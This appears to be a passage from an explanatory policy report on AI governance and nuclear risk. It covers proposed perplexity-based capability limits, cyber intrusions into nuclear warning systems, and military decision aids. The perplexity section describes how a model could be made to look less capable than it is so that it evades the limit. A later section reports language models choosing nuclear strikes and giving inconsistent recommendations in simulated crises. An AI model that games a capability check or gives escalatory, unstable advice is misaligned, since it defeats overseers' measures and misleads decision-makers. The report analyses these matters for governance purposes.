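### Could developers measure capability directly?

In late 2026 the leading American developers began to discuss limiting what models can do rather than how much computing goes into them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

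Suppose that a model reads three words of a new text. Before each word appears, the model assigns probabilities to all the words that might come next. If it gave the three words that actually appeared probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is

(2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4.

The model's perplexity was 4, meaning that its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each of the three words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

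OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in David Manheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposed that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring what models do.

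On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rule.

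Perplexity has one advantage over counting computation. If a developer learns to train a model three times as efficiently, the count of operations stays the same or falls, but the model's perplexity reflects the improvement.

Comparing different developers' models is harder. Models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each developer divides text in its own way. Suppose two models both give the same word a probability of 1/4. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Manheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are. Measuring by characters instead of tokens would fix this problem,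 but the developers would also have to agree on a test text, and OpenAI used its own private code.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work with others on shared measures, but he did not think a limit could be based on loss alone. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and following instructions, and loss does not capture what the model gains from it. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic sees two further problems with such a limit. It would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and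 they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

Loss can stay nearly the same while capability rises. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made between those two models.

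A developer could also make its model look less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear further from the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing development, and would include it in a wider set of rules.

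In arms control between states, checking a limit based on perplexity would be harder than counting chips. Satellites cannot measure perplexity, so inspectors would have to run each model on an agreed text. They would need access to the model, which its owner might refuse, and a way to confirm that the owner had not substituted a weaker one. Even then, the test would cover only the models that a government admitted to having, and inspectors would still need the chip inventory to look for undeclared models.

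### Large training runs and military uses

All these proposals concern the largest models, while Klare is concerned with particular military uses. The two overlap only partly, because some military software is small. Suppose a program for recognising targets takes 10²¹ operations to train, a hundred-thousandth of the illustrative run. About 30 of the same chips, drawing 42 kW, could train it in a day, and a chip inventory or power meter would not single out a job that small.

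Armed forces can also use large models that others have trained. A government could declare its training runs, admit inspectors to every data centre and then connect a permitted model to its early-warning system without breaking the agreement. The inspectors would have no reason to visit the command post where the model was connected.

*Verification for International AI Governance* is fairly optimistic about verification in data centres but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices in sensitive fields, such as weapons. A drone or missile battery contains other secrets that its owner wants to keep from inspectors, and its AI may run on a few chips inside the weapon. An agreement on training could still give rivals warning of a sudden advance in AI, but it would not show them whether the other side had let a model help judge if missiles were on their way.

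## How could a cyber operation lead to nuclear war?

Countries rely on satellites and radars to detect incoming missiles and on communication links to carry the data. Hackers could interfere with any of these. The physicist James Acton has described in two papers how that could start a nuclear war nobody intended. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) considers all kinds of non-nuclear attacks on command and warning systems that serve both nuclear and non-nuclear forces, an overlap Acton named entanglement. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) examines what hacking adds to the danger.

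### Systems with two jobs

American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles and also alert the defences that shoot down conventional ones. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives similar examples from Russia and China. The Russian radars that would warn of a nuclear attack also track objects in space. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either kind of warhead, and some Chinese bases command both nuclear and conventional missile brigades.

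Systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces are tempting targets even in a war that both sides want to keep conventional. China or Russia might attack American warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past American defences. The United States might attack a Russian radar because it helps Russia find American satellites. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls these "incidental attacks", because the harm to nuclear command is a by-product. He expects the risk to grow as conventional weapons improve and more systems serve both purposes. The United States has also cut back its backup systems since the Cold War to save money.

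Some of these war plans would be hard to give up. NATO has few troops in and around the Baltic states, so in a war there the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to give reinforcements time to arrive. A larger permanent force would reduce the need for such strikes, but Russia would see it as a provocation.

### What the other side sees

Suppose China and the United States are fighting a conventional war, and Chinese hackers enter the network that carries data from American warning satellites. Their orders are to interrupt the data for a few minutes while conventional missiles fly towards an air base.

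American technicians find unfamiliar code in the network. They can see where it is, and perhaps that it is sending data out, but they can't see the hackers' orders. It takes time to work out whether the code could also do damage, and even if it can only copy files, the hackers could use the same access to install something worse. The technicians may not know who put it there either, since Russia and North Korea also have reasons to break into American nuclear networks.

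Then the satellite data stop, and the president's advisers may have only minutes to consider whether the cause is an equipment fault, a conventional raid or the start of a nuclear attack.

### Spying that looks like an attack

A government at war with a nuclear power has a good defensive reason to spy on its enemy's command network, which is to learn whether the enemy is preparing to use nuclear weapons. An intruder in that network might be able to follow mobile missiles as they move, whereas no practical group of high-resolution satellites in low orbit could watch one place continuously.

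The state that finds the intruder may mistake the spying for an attack. Even if it correctly concludes that the intruder is only spying, it may still worry, because an adversary that knows where its missiles are could destroy them. Acton adds that finding an intruder proves to a state that some of its defences have failed, whereas it seldom learns whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines how Chinese and American leaders and military organisations approach intrusions that prepare for a later attack. It concludes that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a future crisis between the two countries "cannot be dismissed". The evidence would hardly support a stronger claim.

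A government may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered somebody had broken into its military networks. According to Richard Clarke, a White House official at the time, the government assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Investigators are now better at identifying attackers but still need time.

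### Damage to a warning system

Hackers might damage a warning system on purpose, as in the example, or by accident when code meant for a conventional network spreads. To prevent such accidents, they need to know what the target network connects to, which is harder to learn than what stands next to a building. They also can't easily test the code on the real network, because its owner might discover the code and fix the flaw it exploits. Physically separating nuclear networks from others helps, but Acton warns that it doesn't eliminate the risk.

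Acton calls one possible result "misinterpreted warning". Washington might conclude that the enemy has blinded the satellites to disable US homeland defences, and that a nuclear strike must be next. The US government said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems. A conventional response could also escalate the conflict, for example if American forces attacked anti-satellite weapons deeper inside the enemy's territory than they had struck before.

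Acton calls another the "damage-limitation window". If a war turned nuclear, the United States would try to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before they were launched and intercept the rest. It would need very good sensors and communications, especially to find mobile missiles. If those systems began to fail, officials might feel they had to act at once or lose the option. Acton later added a preface clarifying that he does not think the United States could disarm Russia or China. He argues that leaders may still be reluctant to give up the plan, partly because they may not understand how badly it would work.

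False data could be worse than missing data. At Natanz, Stuxnet showed operators normal readings while the centrifuges were failing. Similar code in a warning centre could hide a real attack or make the staff doubt everything on their screens.

### Fear of losing the arsenal

China and Russia worry more than the United States does about an enemy disarming them. Acton thinks it fanciful that hackers could permanently shut down a nuclear command system, since nuclear states probably have several ways to send an order and could improvise others. He thinks a cyberattack would at best work as a "pause button". But a pause might be enough if missiles were about to hit the silos, and the risk of escalation depends on whether leaders believe this could happen.

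Russian experts have publicly disagreed about whether cyberattacks threaten the command systems of Russia's strategic forces. In *Entanglement*, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov judged these systems too isolated to be vulnerable to hackers, although they considered radio links to satellites less secure. Sergey Rogov, however, called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats, because they could paralyse the whole command system.

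A government might discover a cyberattack only when it tries to launch its missiles and fails. So if it thinks the enemy's hackers are very good, it may suspect an attack without any sign of one. It may also blame hackers for an ordinary breakdown, particularly if the staff responsible for the equipment would otherwise be blamed.

Frightened governments can take dangerous steps short of launching nuclear weapons. Russia might disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or make nuclear threats, and the United States might take any of these as preparation for a nuclear attack. China might also disperse its missiles. It has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but many foreign officials doubt it would keep that promise if its nuclear forces were attacked. In the worst case, a government that expects to lose its arsenal might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the enemy into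 stopping.

Some precautions also create risks in peacetime. A state that fears hackers might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised launches, or let junior commanders launch if they lose contact with the capital. A broken communication link could then look like the start of a war. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, found that the officers he interviewed during the Cold War tended to treat a communications blackout as an attack. Acton calls this example dated because blackouts have become much less likely and the United States no longer delegates launch authority in this way.

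Arbatov and his co-authors believe that politicians and military experts, including those in Russia, underestimate the danger because they assume that escalation would be deliberate. Acton and colleagues point out that this assumption makes accidental escalation more likely. Leaders who hold it will do less to prevent misunderstandings in peacetime, and in a war they will be quicker to interpret ambiguous events as intentional.

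### What should a leader infer from a blackout?

Suppose that at some point in a conventional war there is a 1% chance that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear strike. A blackout of the warning satellites is 90% likely if a strike is coming. It is 10% likely if no strike is coming, because the enemy also has conventional reasons to cause one. After a blackout, the probability of a strike is

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.009 ÷ 0.108 ≈ 8.3%.

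Out of 1,000 such situations, a strike would be coming in 10, and 9 of those would include a blackout. Of the 990 with no strike coming, 99 would also include a blackout. So only 9 of the 108 blackouts, or about 8%, would precede a nuclear strike. An adviser who thinks only about how reliably a blackout precedes a strike could easily tell the president that the chance of a strike is 90%.

The answer depends heavily on whether an enemy would have conventional reasons to attack. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, argues that a nuclear response would have some logic if American warning systems had no conventional functions, because an enemy would then attack them only to prepare for nuclear war. In the example, this would cut the 10% to something like 0.1% and raise the probability of a strike after a blackout to about 90%. Sharing a system between nuclear and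 conventional forces makes each blackout less alarming, but it also makes false alarms about a hundred times as common. These false alarms are tolerable only if leaders remember the innocent explanation, so Acton's simplest recommendation is that governments teach it to their own officials.

Whether to launch also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a strike is coming, *B* the harm that launching first would prevent if it is, and *D* the harm that launching would cause if it is not. Launching looks better than waiting when

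*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

At 8.3%, *B* has to be more than eleven times *D*. A government with submarines that would survive any strike can wait and still retaliate, so it gains comparatively little by launching first. But suppose a leader expects to lose nearly the whole arsenal and believes a small nuclear strike would make the enemy back down. If that leader puts *B* at 60 and *D* at 5, launching has an expected benefit of 5.0 and an expected cost of 4.6. If the enemy would in fact retaliate and *D* is 50, the expected cost is about 46, and the leader would have started a nuclear war by being too optimistic about how the enemy would respond.

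The starting estimate matters just as much. If the leader already thought a strike 10% likely because the enemy had been making nuclear threats, the same blackout would raise the probability to 50%. A second warning sign, as informative as the first, would raise the original 8% to 45%. The 45% figure holds only if the two signs are independent, and one group of hackers could cause several failures at once.

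At 8%, most governments would probably choose something between launching and doing nothing. Acton and colleagues suggest that if Russia lost its warning satellites, it might begin the launch sequence for its ICBMs so that it could fire them at very short notice. Moscow might see this as a modest precaution. An American analyst who noticed it would raise their estimate of the likelihood of a Russian strike, and the United States might then take precautions of its own.

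### An advantage that nobody can announce

Acton is mostly concerned with intrusions that the target discovers or suspects, while Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, worry more about intrusions it never finds.

Nuclear deterrence depends on openness. Because seeing a missile does not help an enemy stop it, the United States and the Soviet Union could let each other see their forces and roughly agree on how terrible a war would be. A cyber weapon loses its value once the enemy knows about it, so a state that has secretly disabled its enemy's command system cannot use that as a threat.

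The secret is therefore useless for deterrence, and it may encourage both sides to take risks. In a crisis, the attacker stands firm because it thinks the enemy can't launch, while the enemy stands firm because it thinks it can. Gartzke and Lindsay set out the possibilities as follows:

| | No actual intrusion | Actual intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Target notices nothing** | Deterrence works normally. | War is most likely, because the two sides disagree about who is stronger. |
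| **Target detects an intrusion and can't fix it** | The target is mistaken. Its rival could bluff it into giving way, or it might launch in panic. | The target may give way, or launch while it still can. |
| **Target detects an intrusion and fixes it** | The target is mistaken, and mistrust grows. | The balance is restored, but mistrust grows. |

Discovering an intrusion may not always lead to escalation, because a government that learns it is weaker than it thought might decide to compromise. But the attacker can exploit this advantage only briefly, before the target repairs its systems.

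States have apparently wanted this kind of advantage before. During the Cold War, an East German intelligence officer obtained documents about an alleged American programme called CANOPY WING. The programme included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders to aircraft and submarines in computer-simulated voices. Gartzke and Lindsay admit that the details are sketchy.

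The most dangerous case in the table requires an intrusion that is thorough, undetected and still working when the crisis comes. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, has since stressed how difficult covert control of a nuclear command system would be. He and Gartzke think the risk is greatest when a strong cyber power faces a much weaker one, as in a crisis between the United States and North Korea. Even then, a cautious government would not risk its cities by relying on code it had never been able to test, but it is uncertain how cautious people would be.

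### A wargame with 580 players

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested this with a wargame that 115 teams played at universities, military colleges and elsewhere. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and seized the territory. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

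The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. Some teams had an exploit that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Others learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. For a third group both were true, and for a control group neither was. Each team wrote a response plan, and the players filled in surveys about their reasons.

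| Team's situation | Nuclear alert in the first scenario | Nuclear use in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Has an exploit | 41% | 21% |
| Has an exploit and is vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Is vulnerable | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

None of the vulnerable teams used nuclear weapons unless they also had an exploit. Fear of losing the arsenal therefore does not seem to have been the main danger, since it should have made these teams the quickest to use nuclear weapons. Many of their players said the vulnerability made them more cautious, in some cases because they doubted that their own weapons would work.

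Confidence caused more trouble. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had an exploit but no vulnerability used the exploit, as did 92% of those that had both. Many players thought an exploit was less likely to escalate the crisis than other attacks because it was covert. More than 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that planned to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 meant to use a cyberattack, about half of them together with other kinds of attack. These results support Gartzke and Lindsay's fear that a secret advantage will encourage a government to take risks.

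Some of the vulnerable teams also took dangerous steps, giving junior commanders authority to launch or handing the decision to an automatic system. One team told its commanders to respond to a successful attack on the command system with nuclear weapons, even if no nuclear attack had taken place.

These percentages come from groups that had, on average, fewer than 30 teams each, so 21% is about six teams. The researchers also deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, and no live opponent responded to the teams' moves. About 16% of the players said they had nuclear expertise.

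A more important limitation for Acton's argument is that vulnerable teams learned of the exploit from a briefing slide that explained what it did, not by finding unknown code or losing their satellites in the middle of a war. The game is therefore fairly good evidence of how people behave when they know of a weakness, but it provides little evidence of how they would interpret a sudden blackout.

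Schneider has since argued, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, that the danger depends on how a state builds its networks. A network with a few large hubs is efficient, but an attacker can be more confident of disabling it. If those hubs also serve conventional forces, an enemy may hit them without meaning to threaten nuclear weapons. Separating nuclear from conventional networks would reduce this risk, but an attacker would then know exactly what it was hitting, which could make a deliberate first strike more tempting. The design she considers safest has many small, well-connected parts and keeps nuclear systems separate, but it is also the most expensive and least efficient.

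### Why cyber operations have rarely escalated

Surveys also suggest that cyberattacks provoke people less than physical attacks do. *Responding to Uncertainty* summarises 2019 work by Sarah Kreps and Schneider, which found that the American public was less willing to retaliate for a cyber operation than for a physical one with the same effects. In a similar survey described by Good Authority, a political science website, respondents were reluctant to use force after a hypothetical cyberattack that killed thousands of Americans, but much more willing to after a conventional or nuclear attack with the same result.

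Another experiment had 800 online respondents choose how to handle a crisis. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred to escalate further, according to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018).

But Leal and Musgrave (2023) found limits to this restraint in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*. They varied several features of a cyberattack at once and found that Americans supported retaliation in kind and became more willing to escalate as damage and deaths increased. None of these respondents had to decide in minutes whether their country was under nuclear attack, so the surveys are better evidence about public pressure on a government than about its decisions in a nuclear crisis.

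Erica and Shawn Lonergan, who wrote about cyber arms control in 2018 as Borghard and Lonergan, explain in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* why governments have shown similar restraint. Cyber operations with strategic effects are hard to plan, unreliable and do limited harm. Because they are secret and deniable, the victim can take time to calm down. Governments also gather intelligence through access to a rival's network, and may not want to lose that access by attacking. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) likewise describes the record so far as calm, but discusses when cyber capabilities might begin to invite war.

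The Lonergans make an exception for a narrow set of conditions in which conventional and nuclear systems depend on each other. This is the case Acton describes, so they disagree with him less than it seems. Most of their reasons for optimism would also be weaker in this case, because an attack on a warning system could do far more harm than the damage to the network would suggest, and a president who thinks missiles may be coming has no time to calm down.

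Recent conflicts do not show whether a cyber operation could lead to nuclear war. US Cyber Command supported the strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, according to a report cited by Trinkunas and Lin (2026), though officials withheld the details. The United States also acknowledged cyber operations during its intervention in Venezuela in January 2026. But neither Iran nor Venezuela has nuclear weapons, so neither could have mistaken an intrusion for an attack on its nuclear forces.

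SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, among recent conflicts in which operations crossed into cyberspace and outer space. It also discusses Spider Web, the operation in which Ukraine used drones to attack Russian strategic bombers in June 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that a conventional attack on part of a country's nuclear forces need not lead to nuclear retaliation. But Russia could easily see that its bombers had been attacked and that its other nuclear forces were intact. A country that found hostile code in its command network would be much less sure what had been attacked and what still worked.

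There is no publicly known case of a cyberattack on a nuclear power's command or warning systems in wartime, so the long record of cyber operations without escalation puts no upper limit on how often such attacks would escalate. If 100 comparable operations had passed without escalation, one could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such operations escalate, but that estimate would cover only operations like those 100. The record does count against the broader claim that cyber operations tend to escalate wherever states use them.

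### Do political aims matter more?

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist who wrote with Mark Massa about entanglement for the Atlantic Council (2021), objects that political aims matter more than technology. On this view, a new weapon is much more dangerous when held by a state that wants to overturn the existing order than by one that is content with it, so analysts who study only the weapon will misjudge the risk.

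The blackout calculation shows why this objection is serious. The enemy's aims help to determine the starting estimate, and raising that estimate from 1% to 10% raised the final one from 8% to 50%. But leaders have to infer those aims from what they see during the war, including any intrusion into a warning network, so a state with limited aims could look like one planning a nuclear strike.

The wargame also offers partial evidence that technology matters even when politics does not vary. All the teams faced the same neighbour with the same aims, but nuclear use in the second scenario ranged from 0% to 21% depending on the exploit and the vulnerability. The neighbour's behaviour mattered too. The share of all teams that put nuclear forces on alert rose from 33% in the first scenario to 81% in the second. Teams used nuclear weapons only if they faced the invasion and had a way into the neighbour's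 command system.

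## How could military AI lead to nuclear war?

Hackers could make nuclear war more likely by interfering with a rival's warning and command systems. Military AI could also raise the risk from within a government's own forces, by changing how officials interpret a warning or how fast their weapons act. The kind of agreement that might help depends on the source of the danger. A state may threaten its rival by owning a technology, or only by using it in a certain way, and sometimes the rival's beliefs matter more than either.

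Direct evidence is scarce. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers it too early to measure AI's effect on nuclear forces. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is less interested in nuclear uses of AI than in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Researchers therefore rely mostly on evidence from older automated systems, surveys and simulations.

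### Decision aids and misplaced trust

A decision aid could contribute to a nuclear war if it combined ambiguous sensor data and classified the result as a probable attack. Officials with only minutes to decide could accept that assessment and order an alert or a strike that they might have rejected after an hour's discussion.

In September 1983, the Soviet warning system showed American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. The system did not use machine learning, but Horowitz uses the case to show what could happen if an officer trusted the machine. People who think a tool is very good stop looking for its mistakes, which is called automation bias. Horowitz expects this bias to be worst when a technology is new and its reputation exceeds its performance. Later, people may instead ignore a tool that has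 become better than they think.

A more accurate machine can therefore increase the risk of nuclear war. In an invented example, a warning system produces 20 false alarms in ten years and the duty officers wrongly pass on 1% of them, so leaders can expect 0.2 false reports of an attack. New software cuts the false alarms to five, but the officers now trust it and pass on 10%, so leaders can expect 0.5 false reports. The new software helps only if the officers pass on fewer than 4% of its false alarms.

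The speed of military AI adds to the risk. At a meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), one panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis by giving diplomats and officials time to talk, but much of the military interest in AI is in removing delay.

It is hard to say exactly where a decision aid becomes dangerous. The American president already has one, a binder of reference material called the Black Book. In a paper for the meeting, Austin Long, a nuclear policy researcher at MIT, imagined replacing it in stages. The first version would put the same pages on a tablet. Later ones would add links to databases, predict what information the president was looking for, and finally recommend courses of action. Long thinks each stage could be reasonable but would probably add some risk.

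The danger comes from how the software is used, since it could also help a general plan fuel deliveries. A rule would have to restrict what the software does in a nuclear command post.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested what large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would do in a nuclear crisis. This work began with wargames in 2024. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five models in those games escalated at first but rarely took nuclear action.

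In the best-known test since then, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

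The players had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave every option a number, which he hid from the models. The number was 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, 450 for a nuclear strike on a military target and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. He defined "tactical use" as any option numbered 450 or higher.

News reports said that the models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of crises, but the figure has been used for two different measures. The headline of a King's College London press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to threats and other signals, while Payne, quoted in the same release, says that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. Both can be right, because 95% of 21 games is 20. The only game without tactical use was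 a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself.

Payne's definition also puts some threats above the threshold. Threatening the enemy's cities scores 850 and a final warning scores 950, although neither involves firing a weapon. If he counted by score alone, a game could be included in the 95% without a nuclear explosion.

Claude crossed the line in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 crossed it in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less escalatory option, which a rule simulating accidents raised to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

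The rules help explain these results. The player who made the more extreme move usually gained territory, and a player with enough territory won. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but Payne describes no scoring penalty for civilian deaths. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide evidence about language models but very little about how people would behave. They are not surprised that the models escalated, because models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private.

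This is a good objection to using the games to predict human crises, but it matters less if the worry is about the advice models give. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. A model that has learned mainly from threats could advise them badly.

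Two later studies produced very different numbers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models short scenarios written by experts. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Each model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

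In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested models at the other extreme, in a game where launching always wins and the enemy cannot retaliate. Some models launched almost every time. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| Study | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
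|---|---|---|
| Payne | Many turns against a rival, with extreme moves gaining territory | 64% of games |
| Touchent | One decision, with a certain win and no retaliation | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 48% of games would include it. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the rules and the wording. The 95% figure is therefore a result for one game design and doesn't estimate the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

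The most worrying result for decision aids may be the models' inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and in the crisis scenarios all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who asked once would get a clear recommendation and a reason for it, but would not know that asking again might produce a different one.

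### Is launch by machine the wrong worry?

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the defence analyst Peter Singer (2026) thinks studies like Payne's draw attention and money away from more likely dangers. He gives several reasons why governments will not let AI decide on a nuclear launch. There are no data from past nuclear wars to train it on, and an enemy could manipulate its inputs. Armed forces want AI for finding and hitting thousands of moving targets, whereas they choose most nuclear targets in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

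His main reason is political. He argues that leaders would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court judge, so they will hardly let one make the most important decision of their lives, or follow its advice against their own judgement.

This argument is persuasive about launch orders in an ordinary crisis, but less so about advice. A president who makes the final decision may still form a judgement from a summary that software wrote. Automation bias affects the judgement itself, so it can influence the decision even if the president never acts against their own judgement.

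In AI Frontiers, Singer names arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed as the more realistic dangers. He contrasts AI with earlier arms races in which coming second was tolerable. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, but Britain still had to worry about the German fleet. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads to America's 3,700. Leaders seem to believe that coming second in AI would mean losing altogether, so each advance by a rival frightens them more.

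Miscalculation becomes more likely because nobody can tell how well a rival's AI would perform in battle. Knowing the size of the rival's data centres helps only a little.

Singer uses "machine speed" mainly to mean weapons that leave people less time to think. He says leaders traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and respond. Hypersonic gliders, which use AI-enabled navigation to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could by his account cut this to less than ten. He would therefore make these missiles the priority for arms control. Inspectors can count missiles, so this would make part of the AI problem easier to inspect, but it would do nothing about the software in command posts.

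### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A second-strike force survives largely because the enemy cannot find it. Satellites and other sensors collect more data than people can examine, and Long notes that the US agency that analyses satellite images already uses machine learning to sort them. Better software might pick out a missile launcher under trees, or connect faint traces of a submarine that analysts had overlooked. An attacker could then hope to destroy these weapons before their owner used them. The Federation of American Scientists warns that the owner might feel pressure to launch them before they are destroyed.

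An attacker that finds a mobile launcher then has to keep following it or guess where it will go, because it can move while the missile is in flight. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the launcher drives away at 40 km an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 km, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. Software cannot supply data that no sensor recorded, and submarines give sensors much less to detect than trucks do.

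The attacker also has to find nearly all of them. Suppose that a small nuclear state has 20 mobile launchers and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

A seemingly modest software improvement, from 90% to 99%, would greatly improve the attacker's prospects. Even then, the attacker would have an 18% chance of facing at least one surviving nuclear missile, which should be enough to deter any government that is not desperate. A state with hundreds of launchers or several submarines at sea would be much safer.

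The owner of the launchers does not know which row of the table applies, because a rival will hide how good its tracking software is if it works well and may exaggerate its quality if it works poorly. The owner may prepare for the worst by building more missiles, spreading them out or letting junior commanders launch them.

Horowitz thinks states' use of AI in nuclear systems will depend mainly on how confident they are in their second-strike forces, the weapons they could still use after being attacked. He expects states that feel secure to avoid dangerous uses because they can wait and still retaliate, while states that fear losing their weapons have more reason to automate warning or retaliation. If he is right, software that tracks a state's nuclear weapons could add to that fear and make its other uses of AI more dangerous, even if nobody ever used the software in an attack. His argument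 is plausible, but he infers it from incentives, and there are too few cases to test it.

In this case the danger comes from owning the software and from what the rival believes about it. A rule on conduct would not help much, because governments search satellite images every day, a practice that the missile treaties protected. A limit on capability would have to cover software that inspectors could not distinguish from ordinary image analysis. Making the weapons harder to find might reduce the danger more than either measure.

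### Swarms and shared targets

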